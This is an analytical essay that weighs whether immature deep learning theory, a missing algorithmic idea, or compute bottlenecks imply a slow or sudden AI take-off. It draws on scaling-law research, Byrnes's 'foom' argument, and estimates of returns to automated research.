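Physicists often measured a regularity long before they could explain it, and Simon and colleagues expect deep learning to develop the same way. Scaling laws are the most famous example of a regularity in deep learning that has been measured but not yet explained. Theorists have proposed that the exponents come from the geometry of the data, the way networks pack many features into few neurons, or the mixture of easy and hard tasks in a dataset, but none of these ideas predicts the exponents reliably.

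They have made more progress with a regularity called the edge of stability. If the loss is a valley with curvature S, and a network's only weight is a distance x from the bottom, then the slope there is Sx, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weight to (1 − ηS)x. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, each step multiplies the distance by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, so each step takes the weight farther away and it diverges. The boundary is at S = 2/η, which is 200 here.

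*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that successful training typically crosses that boundary, though one might expect it to stay safely below. The sharpness, which is the maximum curvature of the loss, rises until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers just above it. The loss goes up and down over short periods but keeps falling over longer ones.

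Later work explained why the weights don't fly off. Real valleys aren't perfect parabolas, and the oscillations push the weights toward places where the valley is less steep. Averaging out the oscillations gives a smooth path, called the central flow, that closely matches real training runs. This is probably the best example of a theory that explains something surprising about realistic networks.

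The theory of gradient descent at the edge of stability is still incomplete. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (September 2026) described the original derivation of the central flow as heuristic and supplied a more formal one for a special case, in which the loss is one function plus a very small multiple of another. The sharpness of the loss levels off cleanly only when every training step uses the entire dataset, whereas language models train on one batch at a time. Theorists understand why the sharpness stops rising, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks in the first place.

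### Tuning a large model by tuning a small one

The theory of wide networks has had one major practical success. Before training a model, engineers must choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate. They can't afford to try many combinations on a huge model, but the best settings for a small one may be wrong for a large one. In an image-recognition experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the network's width grew from 256 to 8,192.

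The paper explains the remedy with a sum of random numbers. If heads counts as +1 and tails as −1, the total of 100 coin flips is typically about 10 away from zero, and the total of 10,000 flips is about 100 away. Scaling the total to a typical size of 1 requires multiplying it by 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so copying the multiplier from the small problem to the large one would give a result ten times too big. If the multiplier is written as α/√n, where n is the number of flips, α is 1 in both cases and can safely be copied.

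Maximal update parametrization, or muP, does the same for the learning rates and starting weights of each layer. Theorists derived its exponents by finding which ones preserve rich learning at infinite width. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and their colleagues tested the method by tuning a model with 40 million weights and copying its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as pre-training. Simon told Imbue that the technique was heavily used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has since become part of how engineers think about scaling.

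This saving is real but limited. The method doesn't transfer settings such as dropout and weight decay, which help prevent a network from fitting its training data too closely. Yang and colleagues relied on experiments instead of a derivation for changes in depth and batch size. Simon and colleagues add that the theory, which describes infinitely wide networks, doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths engineers use.

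Theory supplied an elegant answer to this problem, but engineers can also tackle it by measurement. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that some developers find the best settings at several model sizes and fit a curve through them.

### Separate networks that turn out alike

The last line of evidence comes from comparing separately built and trained networks. Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. When researchers gave the same noise to large diffusion models with different architectures, the models produced nearly identical pictures.

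Even a model trained on text and one trained on images can represent things in similar ways. Researchers can test this by giving captions to the first and the matching pictures to the second, then checking whether items that lie close together inside one model also lie close together inside the other. The match improves as the language models get better at language. Simon and colleagues find this encouraging because behavior that many different systems share may have a simple explanation, perhaps in the structure of the data.

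How much the networks really converge is uncertain. Researchers can measure the similarity of two sets of internal representations in several ways, and Simon and colleagues cite recent work in which the apparent convergence depended crucially on the measure used. They don't yet know which measure is right or how wide a range of networks the pattern covers.

### What researchers can predict before training

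With these tools, a company about to train a large model can forecast its loss and choose a good learning rate, but it is much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) revisits 46 tasks from earlier work on predicting abilities. Performance improved predictably on only 18 (39 percent). On the rest, as models grew, performance fell, changed direction, fluctuated too much to show a clear curve, followed no trend, or stayed flat before suddenly improving. Realistic changes to the training data or experimental setup could also change the relationship so much that the old formula no longer applied.

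Researchers have tried more complicated formulas and intermediate measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026), reliable prediction was still difficult.

Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that if two models have the same pre-training data and reach the same loss, they have the same abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to reach a given loss can therefore expect the resulting model to have the same abilities. But this holds only while the data stay the same, and data are what theorists understand least. Simon and colleagues say that natural data have defied simple characterization. A company can test two datasets and see which produces the better model, but no theory explains in general why one dataset works better than another.

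Theory is even further from predicting a model's goals and habits. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to identify the features and circuits inside a trained network) to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They regard interpretability as largely qualitative so far, and its researchers don't yet agree on a mathematical definition of a feature. Predicting a model's goals from its training setup would require connecting all three levels, which nobody has done.

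### A theory within ten years

Simon and colleagues list ten open directions that they expect the theory to resolve in the next decade. One is to predict scaling exponents. Another is to explain why optimizers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight, consistently beat plain gradient descent on large language models. This basic question about a method in everyday use remains open. Others concern what a feature is, what structure natural data have, and whether theorists can eliminate hyperparameters.

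Simon told Imbue that he expects today's separate areas of understanding to grow and merge into something like a comprehensive theory "in the next decade or so". His optimism has some basis, since large models have given theorists far more to study, researchers have arrived from physics and neuroscience, and experiments are quick. But theorists have already worked on neural networks for decades without producing such a theory, and a list of good questions is weak evidence about when someone will answer them.

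Even on this optimistic schedule, the theory might not arrive until around 2036, but the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Both forecasts can be right only if AI can take over the research without such a theory or finds the theory much sooner than people would.

Simon and colleagues discuss the second possibility as the objection that AI will understand itself before we do. They reply that theory is already useful, so work on it will bring benefits in the near term. They also think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and that breakthroughs are more likely to come from human scientists working with AI. Finally, they argue that people will need a theory they can read to oversee AI systems.

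Only the second part is relevant to speed, and that prediction has little support. A system good enough to replace every human researcher at an AI company could presumably work on theory too. The conditions that make Simon and colleagues hopeful about human theorists would also help the system, which could quickly run experiments and compare the results with predictions. It might have more trouble with questions such as what counts as a feature, because no experiment produces a score that identifies the right definition. The ten-year horizon is best read as a forecast that assumes human researchers still determine how fast the theory develops.

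### The cost of trial and error

Immature theory supports a slow take-off only when combined with a further assumption, and skeptics can make that argument in at least three ways.

One argument is that ideas in deep learning are expensive to test. A researcher usually has to train a network to find out whether an idea works, whereas an engineer with a good theory of bridges can reject most bad designs on paper. An idea that helps a small network also may not help a large one. If progress depends on large experiments, a company with 20 million automated researchers would still have to wait for its computers to run them.

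Lourie and colleagues write that the cost of pre-training research has grown exponentially, and that most of the cost of developing a model now comes from experiments rather than the final training run. Even simple questions can take a long time to answer. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain normalization layers that keep the numbers passing through the network within a manageable range, and the field took years to settle where to put them.

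However, the same study suggests that researchers could learn much more from small experiments than they usually do. Earlier work had found that scaling laws estimated from models with 100 million weights or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with between 4 million and 34 million weights, then tested them on models with up to 268 million. They concluded that the main problem was poor tuning. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and they still couldn't estimate one reliably with 16. A law became clear with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256.

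Small models need this much care because few combinations work well for them. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 percent for models with 4 million weights to 28.1 percent for models with 134 million. Earlier researchers had therefore been least thorough with the models that needed the most care. Being thorough with small models is practical, since one with 4 million weights trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Training all 256 versions would take less than 11 days on one processor, or less than an hour on 256. Lourie and colleagues re-examined the normalization question with small, well-tuned models and found that placing the layers before each main computation works better as models grow.

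An automated researcher seems ideally suited to searching through hundreds of settings, so the lack of a theory of deep learning isn't enough to support the argument from cost. That argument also requires that small experiments can't replace most of the large ones, and that AI won't become much better than people at guessing which large ones are worth running.

Lourie and colleagues give skeptics some support on the first point. Their largest model was tiny by current standards, and they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate a loss. They also expect that research on data will need different techniques from research on models. It would be unsurprising if studying architectures came to require few resources while studying data still required many. That would slow an automated company but not stop it.

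### Obstacles that nobody can schedule

Even with cheap experiments, progress could be slow if researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Nobody can list the remaining stages of work on superintelligence and estimate how long each will take, as a builder can for a bridge. Forecasters therefore extend a trend that reflects only the obstacles researchers have already overcome.

*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* applies this point to engineering. Almost every product runs into situations that its designers didn't anticipate, and engineers accept that getting from a successful prototype to the mass market often takes five or ten years. Machine learning became widespread in advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm. Its practitioners got used to calling a problem solved when a system did well on a laboratory benchmark, which is a poor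 standard for medicine or self-driving cars.

Failures matter less in AI research than in driving. A company can make good use of an AI researcher that fails nine times out of ten if the successes are easy to recognize. But the comparison with driving does apply to full automation, which requires AI to handle the unexpected cases as well.

*AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, a forum post written when GPT-3 was recent, uses the lack of theory to question expert forecasts. It argues that people who build networks by trial and error don't necessarily know why the networks succeed, so their forecasts may rest on the same impression of rapid progress that any informed layperson has. The writer put the chance of AGI within 50 years below one half, but admitted to having only a weak justification.

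Several people replied that if nobody understands deep learning well enough to say that it will soon reach AGI, then nobody understands it well enough to say that it won't. Ignorance would then justify wide error bars, but not confidence in a late date. One person added that if a lack of theory made experts less trustworthy, experts who did understand their models should have been more trustworthy. Experts in symbolic AI, the older approach in which people wrote the rules by hand, understood their models, yet it would have been a mistake to trust their timelines 50 years earlier.

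These replies are right, but the effect of wider error bars depends on the forecast's date. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 and then becomes less certain can move the date only a few months earlier but decades later, so most of the probability they move will go to later years. The same loss of certainty should make someone who expected superintelligence in 2080 take earlier dates more seriously. Immature theory is thus an equally good reason to doubt confident forecasts that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or in the distant future.

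A skeptic who concludes that superintelligence is probably far away has to assume that the unknown obstacles matter more than the unknown shortcuts, and that automated researchers wouldn't overcome those obstacles much faster than people would. Even if both assumptions hold, the obstacles might delay expert-level AI without slowing the take-off that follows.

### The distance between loss and ability

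The remaining argument is that falling loss is a poor measure of progress toward general intelligence, because loss is an average over all the text and some important abilities may hardly affect it.

Suppose one token in every 10,000 depends on a difficult step of reasoning. A model that can't do the reasoning gives the right token a probability of 1 percent, and a model that can gives it 99 percent. Learning to do this reasoning would lower the model's average loss by less than 0.0005. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, going from 10 billion to 100 billion weights lowers the loss by hundreds of times as much, so the curve wouldn't show whether a model had learned to do the reasoning.

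Smooth improvement can also produce sudden success. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole task in about 0.5 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in about 60 percent of attempts. This is one reason a task can show no progress for a long time and then a breakthrough. Lourie and colleagues note that better metrics remove only some of this irregularity.

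The argument is strong against anyone who infers the arrival of superintelligence from falling loss. But forecasters who expect a take-off in 2027 mostly use measures much closer to the ability they are forecasting, such as the length of tasks that AI can complete and the share of a company's research that it does. The argument applies to these measures only if they also leave out something essential, such as the judgment to choose a good research problem. Forecasters can't easily rule this out, but skeptics need separate evidence for it, because gaps in the theory don't show that AI will lack any particular ability.

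Because we understand deep learning so poorly, the missing ability could also be close. A smooth loss curve could be the sum of many sudden improvements, each too small to see. In the example with two patterns, the network had learned only 5 percent of the weak one after 2,000 steps. At that pace, it would have needed about 40,000 steps in all, but the network had learned almost all of the pattern by step 5,000.

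## The case that a missing idea makes take-off later but more sudden

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, expects immature theory to delay take-off and then make it unusually fast. Skeptics usually treat immature theory as a reason to expect slow progress. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that somebody will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm that can. He expects that very little work will then separate an unimpressive system from a superintelligent one ("foom" is slang for that sort of leap). He guesses that over 95 percent of people in AI safety and governance instead see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

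### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes starts from the human brain. People invented farming, computers and rockets with a brain that evolved for none of these, and its design has to fit into a rather small genome. Like Yudkowsky, he points out how little evolution separates it from a chimpanzee's. Byrnes attributes most of this ability to the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He sees the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm and calls the principle behind it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how it works. If one were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that did what the cortex does, but existing simulations are toy models.

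Byrnes thinks language models lack this core. They get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which gives them many abilities quickly but limits them to what people already know. Children can go beyond their examples, as they did in Nicaragua, where children who had grown up without a grammatical language created a new sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do anything similar.

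Byrnes says he won't defend the claim that language models can't reach superintelligence, although the rest of his argument depends on it. He also expected them to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines and programming libraries. METR's guess that AI accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace counts against that expectation. Still, a tool could double the pace of research and lack something that superintelligence requires.

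He also estimates that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will remain. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the same work at millions of person-years. He compares the new AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Such a system reaches human level only with difficulty, but because it doesn't copy people, there is no reason for its progress to stop there. Its developers could also enlarge it, speed it up, and combine what many copies had learned.

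Byrnes expects the new approach to need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics processor could train a human-level system from scratch, with about a thousandth of the compute that went into leading language models in 2022. With a few better chips, training might take a couple of weeks. He therefore expects at most about two years between the approach seeming irrelevant and superintelligence arriving, and thinks a single training run might be enough to get from one to the other.

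He explains how this differs from other fast take-offs with a formula from Nick Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect automated research to cause a take-off think both will rise, but optimization power will rise faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once somebody has the right idea. The take-off he expects would be sudden even if AI systems did no AI research, and Good's loop would only shorten the end of it.

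In June 2025, Byrnes guessed that the new approach was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050. He defended the early end by noting that language models had gone from not existing to GPT-4 in five years, and the late end by noting that simple ideas can take decades to find. He added a note to the essay in July 2026 but didn't change these dates. On December 4, 2026, he wrote in *My AGI safety research* that the main threat he works on is the same as in 2019, so the year's progress in language models hasn't changed his basic picture.

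### What a hundredfold saving would release

A better algorithm could take effect quickly because the chips to run it already exist. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and trains its best model by running them all for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. A researcher then finds a method that achieves any given result with a hundredth of the compute. Assume it runs equally well on the same chips, needs no data that the company lacks, and keeps its advantage at every size.

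The company could now train an equally good model in one day. If it used all its chips for the full 100 days, it would get a model that used to require 10 million chips running for 100 days. Reaching that number of chips by doubling its stock every year would take between six and seven years, but with the new method the company only has to write the code and run the training. Smaller groups would gain too, since 1,000 chips could now do in 100 days what used to take 100,000.

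This is a large jump, but how close it would bring superintelligence depends on how fast AI was already improving. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares two estimates of how fast the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability has been falling. At the older estimate of 3 times a year, a hundredfold saving equals about four years of algorithmic progress. At the newer estimate of 16 to 60 times a year, it equals 13 to 20 months. Such a saving would produce superintelligence at once only if the existing trend was already within a few years of it. Byrnes expects a larger effect because he thinks the new algorithm would have abilities that language models lack at any size.

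Comparisons with people suggest that present methods waste a great deal. A comment under Byrnes's essay puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, and Byrnes cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, about 67 times as much. The lifetime figure is very uncertain and leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain. Models also need far more data than people do. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from a given amount of data, and thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks at very high learning rates on small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets as a remedy. This is only a hypothesis, but it shows that people are looking for the missing idea inside deep learning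 as well as in neuroscience.

Smaller reductions in training compute have already happened without causing a take-off. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours for its final training run, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek achieved this by combining several improvements, including a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the network for each token.

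### One leap or many small steps

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years would be far too low if the new algorithm needed a long series of refinements, as language models seem to have done. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced important innovations one at a time in small models, and could account for a gain of less than 10 times.

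Much of the difference seems to come from innovations that help more as compute increases. Byrnes explains how this can mislead in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose the transformer's advantage over the previous architecture is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. A company that adopted the transformer in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of its models would appear to have improved its algorithms another tenfold.

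Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the core learning algorithm has become at most about 10 times more efficient since 2018. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that this reduction could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running them more efficiently and 8 from better data.

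If that is right, researchers soon get close to the best that a given approach allows, so a new approach might also mature quickly. Byrnes doesn't consider this strong evidence, and he chose the factors to show that his account was possible. He also sets aside the gains from data because he expects brain-like AI not to depend on training data in the same way, which is a lot to assume about an algorithm nobody has found.

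Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that algorithmic gains that grow with scale could support arguments for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. They also have mixed implications for Byrnes's argument. A method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3 in a small test and 100 in a huge training run could look unremarkable until a large company tried it, and then cause a sudden jump. But it would favor whoever had the most chips, whereas Byrnes imagines a small group with very few.

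### Why critics expect earlier and weaker versions

A common objection, similar to Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, is that somebody would already have found such a profitable idea. Byrnes concedes that big, valuable breakthroughs rarely come many years later than they could have. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, but no industry was spending billions of dollars to find either. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. It is a better comparison because many brilliant people had tried to prove it. The brain is his best evidence, though it proves only that a better learning algorithm exists, not that it is simple.

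Another commenter points out that several architectures, including Mamba and xLSTM, now match the transformer without substantially beating it, and infers that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone else replies that the bottleneck could lie in the whole approach. The reply is persuasive, because these architectures all learn by gradient descent on much the same kind of text. Their similar performance suggests that another variation on the transformer won't change much, but it is little evidence about what a different way of learning could do.

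Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a stronger objection in the comments. He argues that somebody will have an inefficient version of the new algorithm before anyone has an efficient one, and will run it on an enormous number of chips or combine it with a language model. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate big parts of AI research. The transformer's history fits this expectation. Earlier translation networks already used attention, and the transformer's effects took years to appear.

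Byrnes replies that an early version wouldn't impress anyone, because language models can already do so much. By the time it could do something they couldn't, it would be nearly finished. One critic answers that the brain might depend on, say, 20 separate innovations. Since evolution works by small changes, each should have been useful when it appeared, so engineers who found only some of them should have something useful. But engineers might not find the innovations in the order evolution did. Another commenter compares this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece, which may produce nothing that works until the last piece is added.

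Both sides draw on the game of Go. Greenblatt notes that programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, but he also estimates that between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. He warns that a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and that the final version was larger and trained for much longer. Still, the field progressed gradually for decades before a new method surpassed everyone in days. Greenblatt answers that if language models correspond to the older Go programs, they should automate a substantial part of human work before the new method arrives. The new method would also first succeed with vast computing resources, as AlphaGo did. Take-off would then be sudden, but it would start from a large company in a world that AI had already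 changed.

In 2025, Greenblatt gave a 3 percent chance to an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. He gave a higher chance, about 10 percent, to a sudden jump that equals at least two years of normal progress and happens before AI fully automates AI research.

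### If language models find the idea

The missing idea would cause less delay if AI systems found it themselves. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) agrees with Byrnes that transformers won't be enough, but expects them to speed up the search for something better, and gives a range of 2 to 10 years, weighted toward the early part. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists paradigm shifts and recursive self-improvement among four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement could itself produce a paradigm shift.

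Byrnes disagrees that language models will make the discovery, and adds that he would worry about what follows it in any case. But a proof found with AI settled his own example, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, so AI can contribute to a discovery that had defeated people for more than 150 years. Finding a new learning algorithm is a different task because nobody can write down in advance exactly what to look for. Still, if the algorithm needs little compute, as Byrnes believes, automated researchers could test candidates without much compute.

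### How long the wait might be

Even if language models can't find the idea, the wait may be short. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, addresses people who think AGI needs a new paradigm and conclude that it must be far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable idea came t years ago, the chance of waiting at least another s years for the next one is

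t / (t + s)

The chance of waiting is one half when s equals t, and three quarters when s is a third of t. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is a 25 percent chance of an equally important idea within three years. The same calculation for deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, gives a little over five years. Extending it to later dates, and to an older idea on his list, gives:

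| Last idea of similar importance | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 2046 | 2085 | 2203 |

Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't justify ignoring the next few years. But the rule, which uses only the age of the last idea, also leaves a 25 percent chance that the next idea as important as the transformer comes after 2053. If AGI needs something as fundamental as the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, the rule supports the people he is criticizing. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule suggests because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will soon help them.

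Alexander also expects a new idea to take effect faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, which they have now done. Yet he predicts that a new paradigm would pick up where language models stalled and progress at the same rate. That would happen if companies switched as soon as the new method became slightly better than the old one. If it arrived with a hundredfold advantage, the hardware he says is already available would push progress well above the old trend.

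### Why "not understood" doesn't mean "slow"

A delay can make the eventual jump larger. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, an idea that came five years late could be run on 32 times as many chips. Someone who moves their forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2032 because deep learning is poorly understood should therefore also consider a faster take-off in 2032.

Whether take-off is sudden depends on whether the missing knowledge is one large discovery or many small ones. A single discovery could cut the compute needed by a factor of 100 within months. Twenty discoveries that each saved about a fifth of the remaining compute would give about the same reduction, but at two a year they would take ten years and look like ordinary progress. Language models have improved in both ways, and without a theory of deep learning, nobody can tell which kind of discovery is still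 missing.

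## The case that bottlenecks keep progress gradual

Progress could stay gradual even if no idea is missing and AI systems take over AI research completely. Each improvement might take more research than the one before, and millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers or data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

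Ramez Naam, a futurist who predicted the solar and battery booms early, doesn't habitually underrate technology. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and is superhuman in some narrow fields. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive benchmark gains bring sharply diminishing benefits. Companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the present pace, so better AI may only keep progress from slowing. Naam still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology ever has. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

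Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is about a software-only explosion, in which ten years of progress might fit into six months even though the amount of real data barely grows. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040, which still allows for rapid change before then. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

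### When automated research speeds itself up

Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Most attempts to answer this use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much AI work a company gets out of a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research labor. Software then grows at the rate

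g = constant × L^λ / A^β

The exponent λ equals 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and it is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. For example, if β is 2/3, once software is eight times better, a company needs four times as many researchers to improve it at the same percentage rate.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. But the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run, and therefore L, rises in proportion to A. Setting A to 1 at the moment of full automation, and calling the growth rate at that moment g0, gives

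g = g0 × A^(λ − β)

Researchers usually describe the loop with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Growth speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles.

The same equation gives the timing. Because A grows at rate g, the growth rate itself changes by (λ − β)g² per year, and its reciprocal therefore changes by a constant amount:

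1/g = 1/g0 − (λ − β)t

Suppose software is improving sixfold a year when automation is complete, so that g0 is the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.79. If λ is 1 and β is 2/3, then r is 1.5. If λ is 1 and β is 1.25, then r is 0.8. The two cases separate quickly:

| Time since full automation | Pace if r = 1.5 | Software gain if r = 1.5 | Pace if r = 0.8 | Software gain if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
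| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.9-fold | 0.82 times | 2.2-fold |
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 15-fold | 0.69 times | 4.4-fold |
| 18 months | 9.6 times | 890-fold | 0.60 times | 7.8-fold |

If r is 1.5, the pace rises tenfold in about 1.5 years, and two months later the formula gives an infinite growth rate. If r is 0.8, the pace halves in a little over two years.

The value of r determines whether the loop accelerates but not how soon. If λ were 0.5 and β were 1/3, r would still be 1.5, but the tenfold increase would take three years.

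A value of r below 1 also doesn't rule out a burst of progress. The figures in the table hold only if automation leaves the initial pace unchanged, but a company that suddenly gained millions of researchers might start out much faster. If the pace jumped tenfold at the start and r were 0.8, software would improve 16-fold in under three months, which would otherwise take about a year and a half. The pace would take two years to fall back to its original level, and by then software would be 10,000 times better. Someone who expects r to be below 1 therefore needs a further reason to expect gradual progress, such as a shortage of compute that prevents the initial jump.

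### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) does this for the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance. That compute has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these rates gives an r of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Doubling cumulative research would then make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to sustain the loop.

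Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced one for language models and one for computer vision, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also studied computer vision. In 2024, Erdil and two colleagues used data on chess programs.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
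| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, gave a range of 1 to 4 for several fields.

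Most of the central values are above 1, which counts against confidently ruling out an explosion. But four of the five ranges in the table include 1, and the inputs are hard to measure. Counting papers about language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections that transformers took from computer vision, and counting staff at AI companies misses academics. If the number of uncounted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, the true r is higher than the estimate.

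All these estimates also come from a period when companies were buying far more chips every year. A software explosion would, by definition, happen without that growth.

### Compute as a second ingredient

Research on deep learning needs experiments, and experiments need compute. Economists often describe production from two ingredients with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For research, it can be written as

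Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is compute and L is labor, with today's values all set to 1. The equal weights of 0.5 are an assumption. ρ measures how well compute and labor can replace each other. When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, adding labor pushes the pace toward a ceiling, because L^ρ shrinks to zero and leaves only the compute term. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make progress only 32 times as fast.

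| Research labor, with compute fixed | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The column for −0.4 matters because Erdil's former colleagues at Epoch AI used an equivalent figure. They took it from a study of American manufacturing, noted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, and argued that with such a value, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

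Any ceiling eventually stops the loop from speeding up progress, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort can no longer keep up. With β at 2/3, λ at 1 and a ceiling of 32, progress would slow to its starting pace or below by the time software was about 180 times better. With a ceiling of 5.7, this would happen by the time software was about 13 times better. A 180-fold improvement would still be an enormous change if it took a few months.

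Even without a ceiling, the loop may not keep accelerating progress. When ρ = 0, extra labor can always raise the pace of research, but how much depends on labor's share of research costs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive a condition for this case that is equivalent to requiring r times labor's share to exceed 1. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models, so the loop would need an r above 3, which is higher than every central value in the table of estimates.

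### Evidence from four AI companies

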